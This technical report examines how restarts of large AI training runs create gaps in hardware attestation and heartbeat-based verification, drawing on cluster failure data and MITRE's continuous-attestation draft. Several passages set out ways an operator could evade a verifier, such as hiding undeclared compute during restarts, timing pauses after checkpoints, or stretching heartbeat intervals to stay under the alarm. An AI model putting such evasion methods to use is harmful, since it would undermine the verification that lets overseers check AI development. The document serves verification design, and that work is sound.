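# Restarts as gaps in the continuous attestation of AI training runs

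## Why a restart interrupts the evidence about a training run

Attestation lets hardware give signed evidence about its identity, firmware, software or activity that someone else can check. Cloud companies already offer it to customers who want to know that nobody has tampered with a rented machine. AI policy researchers have proposed that companies and states training large AI models use it to let an outside party check, through the chips, that the training follows agreed rules. The operator is the party that runs the chips and makes claims about their use, and the verifier checks those claims.

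Training runs often stop, for example because a memory chip fails or a server hangs. The operator then reloads a saved copy of the model, sometimes on rebooted machines and sometimes on different ones. Until fresh evidence arrives, the verifier has an evidence gap, a period for which it holds no valid evidence about a machine or a run. The operator might use the gap for repairs, or for computing that the verifier never learns about. Nobody seems to have published a study of this gap, so this report has to draw on two separate bodies of work, one on keeping training runs going and one on checking them.

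### Thousands of chips in step

A language model learns by repeating one step. It processes a batch of text, computes how each of its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) should change to reduce its errors, and applies the changes. A large model does not fit on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most of this arithmetic, so engineers split the work. Large runs commonly combine three ways of splitting it, which *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) describes. In data parallelism, different groups of chips process different text and then pool the changes they computed. In pipeline parallelism, engineers put successive layers of the model on successive chips. In tensor parallelism, they divide single layers into pieces across chips. When a run uses all three, chips exchange results within every step, so if one drops out, the rest have to wait.

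Aljbab and Barrak tested this by killing one worker in each of eight training configurations. Six halted completely, including the one that combines all three kinds of parallelism. The two that continued did not keep their workers in lockstep. In one, a central server applies each worker's update without waiting for the others, and in the other, workers average their models only with their neighbours. The test cluster had only eight GPUs, and the researchers expect only the structural findings, such as which layouts halt, to transfer to larger systems.

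Large training runs stop often. The training of Llama 3 405B was interrupted more than 400 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to Aljbab and Barrak's summary of Meta's figures. Engineers at Meta have since estimated that a run on 100,000 GPUs would hit a failure every 18 minutes, and Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that recovery at that size can take ten minutes. They divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas and restart only the one with the fault. This saves a lot of time, but each replica has thousands of GPUs, so a verifier would still see a large block of the cluster drop out while the rest keeps training.

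Salpekar and colleagues found that 78% of the unexpected interruptions in a job on about 32,000 GPUs were hardware-related. The rest included software bugs, host maintenance and kernel faults. An operator who wanted to pause a run could probably find a plausible reason easily.

After a restart, a training run continues from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and training state. For example, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), checkpoints in Olmo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's training software, hold the weights, the optimizer's state (running statistics that steer each update), step counters, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator. A checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863 GiB, or twelve bytes per parameter. That is enough for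 three 32-bit numbers, presumably the weight and two statistics about it.

Two features of checkpoints matter later to a verifier. First, Olmo-core labels every saved piece by its place in the whole model, regardless of which chip held it, so the run can resume on a different arrangement of machines. Second, checkpoints are only occasional. Meta's replica system saves a GPU's state to permanent storage every 100 steps, at about 20 seconds a step, so a reboot of the full system can lose half an hour of work that the chips did but no checkpoint shows.

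### What a GPU can attest

NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in question, publishes few details of how its chips attest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process for the H100 GPU from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted calls between software components. An exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The answer has to contain this number, which stops the operator from replaying an old report.
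2. The GPU collects measurements of its firmware and settings. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string that comes out differently if anything in the measured data changes.
3. The GPU signs the measurements and the nonce. The signing key derives from an identity key that the manufacturer burned into the chip's fuses, and which only one security processor on the chip can read.
4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them.
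5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware and drivers.

Intel (2026) published a sample attestation result from its Trust Authority service, which checks NVIDIA GPUs together with the Intel processors that host them. For each Blackwell GPU, the sample lists the hardware model, a unique device number, the driver version (590.48.01) and the version of the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the chip. Secure boot is on and debugging is off. The nonce matches, the signature and certificates are valid, and the measurements agree with the published ones, so the overall result is a pass. Each request covers at most eight GPUs, so one round of checks on a 100,000-GPU run would take at least 12,500 requests.

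NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every possible entry. The entries cover identity, firmware, configuration, the freshness of the report and the status of the certificates. No entry records the job, model or dataset, the number of reboots, or the hours of use. A GPU can therefore pass on every entry whether it is training the model that the operator declared, training a different one, or sitting idle.

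The host machine can supply some of the missing evidence. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data in use, relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU that also produces attestations. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Under the scheme in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), a machine with a modified kernel or firmware fails attestation and never receives the key to its own disk. An operator could in principle include the training program in the measured software. The attestation would then cover the program, but not the data or checkpoint it loads afterwards. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count the verification of workload code as an open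 research problem even where the verifier already trusts the system software.

All of this evidence describes a machine since its last start. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU and its driver agree on a shared secret during start-up and derive from it the keys that protect later traffic. After a reset, they have to agree on a new secret. Suppose a verifier gets clean reports at 10:00 and 10:20, with a reset in between. The reports show that the GPU was in an approved state at those two times, but they don't cover the twenty minutes between them, and the listed claims would not even reveal the reset. An attestation session is the period during which a verifier can treat successive reports as coming from one uninterrupted machine state. The session should have ended at the reset, but the verifier needs some other signal to know that.

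### Three kinds of continuity

"Continuous" evidence could refer to any of three things. The machine's state is continuous if the same firmware and software have run without a reset. The run's sequence of checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, is continuous if each was produced from the one before it by the training the operator described. The record of how the operator used the chips is continuous if it covers every hour, including idle ones. This division is not standard, but people already try to check each part. GPU attestation covers the machine's state. To track chip use, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log every workload in a database, measured in GPU-hours.

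A restart can interrupt one kind of evidence and leave the others intact. If a software bug kills the training program and nobody reboots the server, the machine's state and the sequence of checkpoints both survive. Only the time record has a gap, covering the minutes between the crash and the next useful step. Meta's engineers typically fix a kernel fault by rebooting the affected server. The machine's state is then lost, but the run can still resume from the right checkpoint and keep the sequence intact.

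Replacing a machine complicates the evidence further. Meta keeps a few GPUs on standby and swaps them in for failed ones, so the run may continue on a machine that the verifier has never checked, and the verifier may lose track of the machine that was removed. The sequence of checkpoints can also break without a reset. An operator could pause a healthy machine, load a checkpoint from another run and continue, and every GPU report before and after would be clean.

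### Who wants the evidence, and what exists

Cloud customers have the most modest needs. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), they want to know that a rented GPU is the same physical device over time, belongs to the hardware class on the bill and sits at the advertised site, but many rented GPUs give ordinary tenants no access to attestation. Regulators might want more. A developer could use attestation to prove properties of a training run to a regulator without revealing the model's design, weights or data, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes this use as still needing research.

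The hardest case is an agreement between rival states, where the verifier has to assume that the operator may be determined to cheat. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must check that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and that the operator is not running large undeclared workloads, meaning computing it has not reported. An undeclared workload could run in a secret data center or a known one. For known data centers, Baker and colleagues rely on compute accounting, which means checking that the declared workloads add up to everything the chips could have done. Restarts matter mainly in known data centers, because they can innocently explain why chips are powered on but producing nothing.

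As of early December 2026, customers can buy attestation for individual machines but not verification of whole training runs. Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud both document GPU attestation, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends it to network cards and switches. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identified the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation. Intel's June documentation now covers groups of up to eight GPUs, but not a cluster. Methods that monitor chips from outside, such as the one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), are at the laboratory stage. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by the self-described non-expert David (in Somerville), concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean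 shutting data centers down. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, is milder but also calls for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements. Political preparation is also at an early stage, and the think tank IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

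### Four questions for any scheme

With GPU attestation alone, the verifier often sees nothing when the run stops, because the GPU produces a report only on request. If the training program has crashed but the firmware is intact, the next report looks the same as the last one. If the GPU is in the middle of a reset, it produces no report.

A verifier cannot tell from silence alone what happened to a run. Gu and colleagues point out that confidential computing protects the secrecy and integrity of data but does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host machine can cut the GPU off at will. Under a treaty, that would be the operator, the party being inspected, which makes this a more serious problem than it is for a cloud customer. Silence can also come from the checking side. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's verification service is slow, the nonce may expire before the request completes.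 A heartbeat is a signed report sent at a fixed interval, so the verifier can treat a missing report as a signal. A lease is a permission to run that expires unless someone renews it, so a run that goes silent can lose its permission to continue.

The operator could also use a restart to run other work unseen, because a GPU that has finished rebooting can compute anything until the declared run resumes. Under GPU attestation alone, the operator does not need to wait for a restart, since the reports do not identify the job. The gap matters more for stronger schemes that do track the workload, because a restart may be the only time tracking stops for a legitimate reason.

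Finally, the evidence has to link the resumed run to the old one. The device number in a GPU report shows that the same chip has come back, and a boot counter (a number in protected hardware that rises at every start) could show how often it had restarted. Neither identifies the model, and the run may resume on different chips while the old ones load another model. The link must therefore connect the last checkpoint before the stop to the one the machines load afterwards. For instance, the operator could publish a commitment when saving the checkpoint, which is a cryptographic hash that the operator cannot later match to different data.

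## What a restart involves: a 504-GPU cluster and faster recovery systems

How long a verifier goes without evidence depends on what the operator must do to restart a stopped run. Few operators publish this in detail. One exception is *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) by Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters. The paper analyses a cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter language model, in the second half of 2025.

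The cluster has 63 machines with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each, 504 in total. Training used 60 machines and left three spare. Over 55 days of monitoring, Lablup recorded 17 failures. Five were faults in NVLink, the connection between the GPUs inside a machine. The rest included memory errors, GPUs that disappeared from the machine's internal bus, machines that were unreachable over the network, and machines that had become slow.

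The logs cover 73 days and contain 224 sessions, meaning attempts to run a job across many machines. There were far more sessions than failures, mainly because most attempts never reached training. Of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand, 13 reached training. The longest session ran for 9.3 days, and 60-machine sessions occupied the cluster about 96.6% of the time. If a verifier had demanded fresh evidence at every start, most of that evidence would have been for sessions that trained nothing.

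### One restart, from the fault to new progress

When an NVLink connection fails, the driver, the software through which a machine controls its GPUs, writes a numbered error called an Xid to the machine's system log. By then the GPU has already halted. Lablup searched 751 metrics for early warnings and found none that worked across failure types. In many cases the signs appeared only at the moment of the error, so an operator usually couldn't send the verifier a final report before a machine went down.

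The other GPUs meanwhile wait for data that will never arrive. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, times out after ten minutes by default, according to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Lablup's software also checks for a regular heartbeat from every machine, with time limits between 40 seconds and five minutes. These heartbeats are health checks for the operator's own scheduler and don't involve an outside verifier.

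For a hardware fault like this one, the software isolates the machine and moves the job to a spare. The scheduler starts a job only if it can reserve all 60 machines at once, because a partial set would hang while setting up communication. The cluster has three spares, so the job cannot restart while four or more machines are out of service.

The software then waits ten minutes before it retries. Shutting down and relaunching adds about another minute, so the median gap between automatic attempts was 11 minutes. Next, the GPUs have to reconnect. Each process publishes its network address, and the processes form communication groups, the sets of GPUs that exchange results during training. This takes longer on bigger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

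On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and the training data took much longer than that, with a median of 31 minutes over 20 sessions. The storage system was running at only about a fifth of its maximum read speed, so Lablup doubts that faster network links would help much. Earlier, when engineers first scaled the job to 60 machines, start-up took more than eight hours because all the machines were requesting small pieces of files at once. The engineers cut this to under eight minutes. A verifier with a strict one-hour limit on restarts would have raised a false alarm over this storage bug.

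After loading, the run resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats every step it had taken since then. Lablup examined 23 runs that ended abnormally and found that each lost an average of 0.98 hours of work. The restart interval, the time from when a run stops until it makes new progress, is therefore about 100 minutes, based on typical values of 11 minutes of waiting, 31 of loading and 59 of repeated work. This rough sum mixes medians with an average and assumes that the first retry works. The GPUs would be fully busy for more than half of that time, repeating earlier steps.

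Most of the machines probably stay on during a restart. Lablup noticed that some sessions read more data than they fetched from storage, because the machines' main memory still held a copy from the previous session, which a reboot would have cleared. So when one machine out of 60 fails, the verifier may lose continuity for that machine only, since just the training program stops on the other 59. Data can also outlast a restart on machines that nobody reboots.

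### Process restart, GPU reset or reboot

The type of repair determines which evidence survives. Lablup sorted the Xid codes from its cluster by the action needed for each. The last column of the table below is an inference from how GPU attestation works, since Lablup's report is not about attestation.

| Xid code | Fault | Action in Lablup's table | Attestation session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | GPU drops off the machine's internal bus | Reboot the machine | Ends for the whole machine |
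| 119 | The GPU's control processor fails to answer in time | Reset the GPU | Ends for that GPU |
| 145, 149 | NVLink error | Reset the GPU | Ends for that GPU |
| 31, 43 | Faulty memory access, or the GPU stops processing | Restart the program | Can continue |
| 94 | Memory error that the GPU managed to contain | Restart the program | Can continue |

Lablup lists ten failures in which an Xid identified the machine and the time. Counting each failure by its most drastic action, three called for a reboot, five for a GPU reset, and two for only a program restart.

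The shares are similar on other clusters. *MoFa* (2025), a model for predicting training performance, draws on records from a cluster with thousands of GPUs. In about 30% of that cluster's failures, engineers only had to restart the affected processes, which took 141 seconds on average. In another 60%, the scheduler had to place the failed part of the job again, which took 262 seconds. In the remaining 10%, it had to place the whole job again, which took 307 seconds. In Salpekar and colleagues' 32,000-GPU job, software bugs and communication timeouts caused 16% of unexpected interruptions, and these seem the most likely to need only a program restart. The categories don't match exactly, but most interruptions seem to break the attestation session on at least one machine.

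The codes are a rough guide, though. Lablup's report is inconsistent about code 79. Its table lists a reboot as the fix, but a later passage treats the code as a reason to stop retrying and call support. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* agrees with the later passage and recommends that operators take work off the machine and report the fault. The difference matters to a verifier because a rebooted machine has the same GPU identities as before, whereas a repaired one may have a new GPU.

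The triage guide's entry for code 94, which covers the older A100 GPU, advises restarting the affected program immediately and resetting the GPU when convenient, so that the chip can replace the faulty memory rows with spares. The attestation session then continues after the failure and ends when the operator chooses to reset the GPU. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* adds that a single code may not be enough to determine the right response, because some rules depend on a combination of codes.

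A verifier also couldn't simply ask for the Xid error code behind each stop, because the driver writes Xids to a log on the operator's machine and GPU attestation reports don't include them. Even honest operators often wouldn't have an Xid to show. Lablup found 21 failures, counted by machine, and 11 of them lacked an Xid that identified the machine and the time. Four of those 11 had no known cause.

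### Retries, lapsed licences and excluded machines

A restart often takes more than one attempt. Lablup grouped consecutive sessions with the same task name into 12 retry chains, with 73 attempts in total. In four chains, a retry got the run training again. In three, the first attempt trained and every later one failed, and in five no attempt ever trained. Lablup compares the 33.3% of chains that recovered with the 12.5% of hand-started sessions that reached training. The comparison favors the automatic system because a chain gets several tries, as Lablup partly concedes. Only about four of the 61 individual retries worked, or 7%.

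Most of the failed chains had software or network problems that restarting could not fix. One chain failed 30 times in a row after 25 hours of successful training. At 11 minutes per attempt, the cluster spent more than five hours starting and stopping. Lablup reports that all failed chains together took up 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of training time, but the percentage is only correct if these are hours of the whole cluster.

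When automatic retries restored training, the median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for the 17 recoveries that staff handled. Manual recoveries took up to 53 hours, since faults at night or on a weekend could wait until someone noticed them. The 1.9-hour median comes from only four cases, which varied widely. Two automatic recoveries took 3.25 and 9.65 hours. If both are among the four, the other two must have taken about half an hour or less. Lablup measured these times between training sessions, so they may not include the half hour of loading.

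The two slow recoveries had the same cause. Technicians had replaced faulty hardware, but nobody had renewed the GPU software licences for it. The scheduler would not admit the machines and could not assemble the 60 it needed, so every retry failed for hours. Lablup fixed this by switching to floating licences, which are not tied to particular hardware. Any verification scheme that requires machines to have permission to run could cause similar delays after repairs, so it would need a quick way to issue new permissions.

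Three of the 63 machines account for more than half of all exclusions, cases where a machine sat out a 60-machine job. An exclusion does not prove a fault. Operators kept doubtful machines out of the large job by starting a small session on each, so that the scheduler counted them as occupied. These sessions covered all of the excluded time on one of the three machines and 793 hours, or about 33 days, on another. By contrast, a machine outside the top three missed 393 hours, almost all because the scheduler happened to pick 60 others.

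This is routine, but a verifier would find it hard to interpret. A machine that staff hold back because it is slow and a machine that runs an undeclared workload would both take no part in the declared training while keeping a small session open.

### How much work a stop discards

The hour of training repeated in Lablup's restarts depends on how often the run saves checkpoints. More frequent saves reduce the work lost in a failure but take time from training. The Young/Daly rule, named after papers by John Young (1974) and John Daly (2006), gives the interval that best balances the two.

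Let δ be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints, and M the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the run. A failure happens on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it loses T/2 of work. Since failures happen once every M on average, they waste a share T/(2M) of the run. The sum of the two shares is smallest when they are equal, which gives T = √(2δM).

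If a save takes one minute and failures come three hours apart, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. An average failure then discards about 9.5 minutes of work, and saving and repeating lost work together take up about 10.5% of the run.

Lablup's cluster failed much less often, about once every 56 hours, and saves took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds. For the main phase of training, the rule gives a save interval of 45 minutes, but the run saved every 133.5 minutes. In the last phase, the team shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, which brought the total overhead to 1.82% of the run, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

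The rule assumes that failures happen at random moments, but Lablup's losses didn't fit that pattern. Operators who stopped a run themselves tended to do so just after a checkpoint and lost three to six minutes of work, while unexpected failures later in the interval wasted two to three hours. An operator who wanted to pause a run for a hidden purpose would have the same reason to wait for a checkpoint. A verifier could therefore become suspicious if too many supposed failures came right after a save. The operator could defeat this test by discarding some work each time, but the deception would then use more compute.

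### Restarts on larger clusters

Lablup's cluster is small by the standards of leading AI companies. The usual comparison is Meta's Llama 3 run, which used up to 16,384 GPUs and stopped about once every three hours over 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected ones. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

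Maintenance such as firmware and operating-system upgrades also interrupted the run at least once a day. These stops are particularly troublesome for attestation because a machine with new firmware will fail its check unless the verifier already has the new approved measurements.

More recently, Salpekar and colleagues reported that their 32,000-GPU job trained effectively 95% to 97% of the time. They also broke down the ten-minute recovery at around 100,000 GPUs. Returning all the GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requesting a new set can take up to five minutes, though standby GPUs shorten this considerably. Connecting the GPUs takes over three minutes. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to rebuild its data pipeline and recompile code. With a failure every 18 minutes, a run that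 stops completely for each one would train only 44% of the time.

Restarting only the affected replica raises this to an estimated 80%. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, killing and restoring a replica stalled the whole run for about three minutes. The replica, which has 8,192 GPUs, still takes about ten minutes to repair. The paper describes the repair as finding replacements and then rebooting all the GPUs in the replica. If that means a hardware reset, not just a software restart, one bad GPU would end the attestation sessions of about 8,000 healthy ones. The verifier's gap would then be much larger than the pause in training suggests.

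A run can also be slow for a while after it resumes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers 21.9 days of training on 6,144 GPUs, with 103 recoveries, or about one every five hours. The median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, of which detecting the fault, shutting down and rescheduling took 5.5 minutes and initialising the training program took 4.2.

After that, the GPUs' useful output climbed gradually, taking a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal level and 50 minutes to reach 95%, so the developers put a typical restart at roughly an hour from end to end. If most recoveries were like the median one, the cluster spent about a fifth of the run stopped or still getting back up to speed. Compute accounting would have to allow for this, and an operator could use that allowance to hide something.

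Downtime figures from different companies are hard to compare because the companies define downtime differently. NVIDIA counts time spent saving checkpoints, shutting down and restarting, plus work lost since the last checkpoint. It reports less than 1% downtime from hardware failures on runs with fewer than 10,000 GPUs in 2024 and 2025. Lablup counts the gap between sessions. A treaty or regulation limiting downtime would need a single definition, and the share of repeated work would matter a lot.

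### Recovery in seconds

Researchers are trying to avoid the full restart. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swaps a spare machine into a running job. At every training step, each GPU copies its complete state into its machine's main memory and sends its share of the optimizer state to a partner on another machine. Both transfers happen while the GPUs compute, and the researchers measured no slowdown.

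When a machine fails, the others pause at the end of a step. The system picks a spare, and all the machines rebuild their communication groups. The spare then receives the weights from GPUs that hold the same part of the model, and the optimizer state from the partner's copy. The run repeats at most one step.

In tests, the swap took 17 seconds with 32 GPUs and 30 seconds with 512. An ordinary restart from a checkpoint took 150 seconds on average, not counting the time to repeat lost work. In one experiment, the researchers drew failure times at random, at rates based on Meta's data, for a job on 64 machines. Two failures occurred, and the swaps took 32.6 and 29.8 seconds. One failure came 2,366 steps after the last checkpoint, so an ordinary restart would have meant repeating about 82 minutes of training.

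FFTrainer, by Zhao and colleagues, gets a similar result by shortening each stage of the restart. In a test on 128 consumer-grade GPUs, it took 29 seconds, compared with 994 for Gemini, an earlier fast-recovery system unrelated to Google's models. Gemini spent 813 of those seconds creating software containers and installing packages, which doesn't involve the model. FFTrainer prepares the containers in advance, detects faults through heartbeats sent every second, and loads the model while the machines are still connecting.

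Both systems are still small-scale. PHOENIX's swap time grew with the size of the cluster, mostly because of the communication groups, a stage that alone took Salpekar and colleagues 200 seconds at 98,000 GPUs. Recovery in seconds probably won't carry over to the largest runs unless engineers redesign how the GPUs connect.

A third approach would suit a verifier better. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) handles failures that leave the hardware usable. It keeps the training state outside the training program but on the same machines, so a new copy of the program can pick it up without a reset. On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, it was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing methods tested. Because the GPUs never reset and no new machine joins, the attestation session could continue if the verifier had also approved the software that holds the state in the meantime. By the shares given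 earlier, though, this approach covers perhaps a sixth to a third of failures.

Fast recovery makes it harder to link the resumed run to the old one. A PHOENIX run resumes from a state that exists only in memory. The test run wrote a permanent checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so the last one a verifier could know about might be hours old. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) does without a saved copy. If a group of layers is lost, its method replaces them with a weighted average of the layers on either side and continues training. This works tolerably on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the resumed weights match no earlier state of the run. To check such a restart, a verifier would have to redo the averaging.

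### What a spare machine would have to prove

In Lablup's cluster, the operator has about 40 minutes between a fault and the first resumed step, which should be plenty of time to check a replacement machine. A 30-second swap leaves almost none. Xie and colleagues allow training to resume only if all machines agree on the connections, each piece of the model has exactly one owner, a copy of every piece of optimizer state is available, and half-finished steps do not count. None of these conditions concerns the software on the spare machine. The paper describes no attestation step, which is reasonable for a company that trusts its own machines. Under an agreement with an outside verifier, the spare would be an unknown machine that receives part of the model within seconds.

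The obvious solution is to attest the spare while it waits. Its eight GPUs fit into a single request to Intel's service, and three spares, or even a few dozen, would add little work. Operators could add this step to the checks they already run. NVIDIA's DGX Cloud scripts, for example, check hardware and software before a job starts and could also request an attestation.

A GPU's report doesn't show whether the GPU was reset afterwards, so checking a spare early only helps if the verifier has some other sign, such as a boot counter, that the spare has not restarted since.

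The attestation evidence must also reach the run itself. In PHOENIX, a coordination service keeps the list of participating machines, and the healthy ones send the spare its share of the model. They could encrypt that share so that the spare cannot read it, and so cannot contribute to the run, until it passes attestation, much as some cloud systems withhold a disk key from a machine that fails its check. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues measured how much time this step would add to the swap.

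The machine that leaves may be the bigger worry. PHOENIX replaces machines after network and storage faults as well as GPU faults, so some of the machines it removes will have working GPUs. They also hold a recent copy of their part of the model in main memory. Nothing in the recovery process tracks a machine once it has left the run. The verifier would need evidence from the departing machine too, or at least a record of when it dropped out and when it next reported.

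## Heartbeats across a reboot: MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

If every machine in a run sent signed reports, or heartbeats, on a fixed schedule, a verifier could tell when a machine left the run and when it came back. The most detailed public design for heartbeats comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how machines should send the reports, what the receiver should do when one is missing, and how to treat a machine that has rebooted. MITRE released version 0.9.6 for public comment in May.

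Spina and colleagues wrote for cloud customers. They object that most attestation checks a machine only once, at start-up, so a machine that passed could later load unauthorised code unnoticed. According to the project's web page, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, the other two organisations behind the draft are Fr0ntierX and Invary, which both develop technology for continuous monitoring. An open-source implementation is still listed as future work, and the draft contains no test results, so its recommended timings are only proposals.

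### What a heartbeat contains

The evidence comes in three layers. The platform layer covers hardware and firmware. The image layer covers the software the machine loads, including containers, which package a program with the files it needs. The runtime layer covers what the operating system and programs do while they run, such as which programs start and which network addresses they contact.

Software inside the protected virtual machine compares this evidence with approved values and reaches a verdict of pass, alert or fail. A component called the publisher signs the verdict and sends it out, but the raw evidence stays inside. This would suit a training operator, because the verifier could learn that a machine had passed without seeing anything about the model.

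Spina and colleagues recommend collecting runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default. The platform and image evidence mostly dates from the last start of the machine or container, so a heartbeat can rely partly on measurements taken days earlier. Their non-binding guidance on GPUs calls for a separate report from each GPU and fails the whole machine if one GPU fails, but operators must work out whether repeating these reports at short intervals is practical. They leave attestation of training runs across many machines to future work.

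### Epoch numbers, silence and expiry

Every heartbeat carries an epoch number, a counter that rises with each report from the machine. The receiver rejects any heartbeat whose number is not higher than the last one it saw, so an operator can't pass a check by resending an old heartbeat. The publisher's signature covers the machine's identity, the verdict, the epoch number and the time, so nobody can alter any of them unnoticed.

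If a machine stops supplying evidence, the publisher waits for a set period, then declares the machine failed and triggers the withdrawal of trust. Spina and colleagues call this a dead man's switch and recommend a waiting period of twice the reporting interval. The receiver also keeps its own timer in case the publisher stops reporting, and treats the machine as "Untrusted" when the timer runs out. Under an international agreement, the operator would probably run both the publisher and the machines, so the verifier could rely only on its own timer.

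The system can also issue compliance assertions, signed statements that a machine meets a particular requirement, such as a control from a government security standard. Each assertion expires, and its lifetime should match the reporting interval so that it doesn't outlast the evidence behind it. A fail verdict cancels all of a machine's assertions at once. Expiry is the more dependable safeguard because it works even if the operator interferes with the network and the cancellation never arrives. For example, an assertion issued at 10:00 with a two-minute lifetime is invalid after 10:02 whether or not it was cancelled.

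Verdicts also go into a public log whose entries can't be changed once added. If the publisher sends the verifier something that differs from the log, the mismatch proves that the publisher lied. For a restart, the log would permanently record the time of the last heartbeat, so the operator could not later move the start of an outage. It can't show what happened during the outage, because the machine sends nothing to log. A public log would also let outsiders estimate how many machines a company runs and how often they fail, so rival states might prefer a private log, with a copy held by each side.

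### An 11-minute outage

Suppose a machine sends its last report at 10:00, reboots, and passes a new check at 10:11. Eleven minutes was the median gap between automatic restart attempts on Lablup's cluster, although most machines there probably stayed on throughout. With a report every 60 seconds, the window is two minutes, so the alarm comes at 10:02. The verifier has no evidence for any of the 11 minutes, but it still counts the machine as trusted for the first two and records only the other nine as failed, with no explanation.

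The table shows how the result changes with the reporting interval. The last column assumes 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 machines.

| Reporting interval | Alarm after | Part of an 11-minute outage marked as failed | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 36 million |
| 60 seconds (default) | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 18 million |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 3.6 million |
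| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | None | 1.8 million |

With ten-minute intervals, the outage raises no alarm, and the verifier would detect the reboot only because the machine has to start a new session.

If the window is twice the interval, an operator could also send a report every 119 seconds instead of every 60 and never set off the alarm. The epoch numbers would look normal, because the counter rises only when the machine produces a report. The verifier would receive about 726 reports a day instead of 1,440, so it should check the number of reports as well as their timing.

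Honest operators face the opposite problem, because a network fault between a healthy machine and the verifier looks the same as a crash. Spina and colleagues recommend releasing a workload's keys only to machines that pass attestation, revoking them after a failure, and setting up a failed machine from scratch rather than repairing it in place. These rules make sense for a web service that can move its traffic elsewhere. In a training run where thousands of GPUs work in step, one machine that loses its keys stops all the others, so a three-minute network fault could halt the run.

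The checking service can cause false alarms too. Intel now offers a local verifier for GPU evidence, so a check no longer needs a live response from NVIDIA's attestation service. The local verifier still depends on NVIDIA for approved measurements and certificate status. For training runs, it would make more sense for a missed heartbeat to start an inquiry, and for the verifier to cut off the machine only if the operator can't account for the outage.

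The verifier can also shorten the gap. Spina and colleagues want receivers to be able to request unscheduled checks at any time, so a verifier could ask for evidence as soon as a machine is back on the network. Lablup's cluster typically took another half hour to load the checkpoint and data, and a machine that waited for training to resume before reporting would leave all of that time uncovered.

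### Heartbeats from the job, the operating system or the chip

MITRE's heartbeats come from software that runs alongside the workload. The training program could also send its own heartbeats, perhaps every few steps, and the GPU's security processor could sign reports with as little involvement from the host as possible. Nobody seems to have compared these options for training runs, but how each would behave can mostly be inferred from where it runs.

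| Event | Training program's heartbeat | Operating system's heartbeat | GPU security processor's heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program crashes and restarts | Stops, then returns | Continues | Continues |
| One GPU resets | Stops | Continues | Stops for that GPU |
| Machine reboots | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Operator switches to another job | Stops, unless the new job imitates it | Continues, and may record the new program | Continues |

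A heartbeat from the training program is the only one that tracks the run itself. It is also the easiest to fake, because the operator writes the program and could have another program send the same messages. It would stop at every interruption, including the many failed start attempts that Lablup recorded, so the verifier would get many uninformative alarms.

The security processor's signature is the hardest to fake, but its reports don't identify the job, and current GPUs send them only on request. According to Intel's documentation, client software on the server has to request the evidence through NVIDIA's driver. If the host software hangs, the heartbeat stops even though the chip may be fine.

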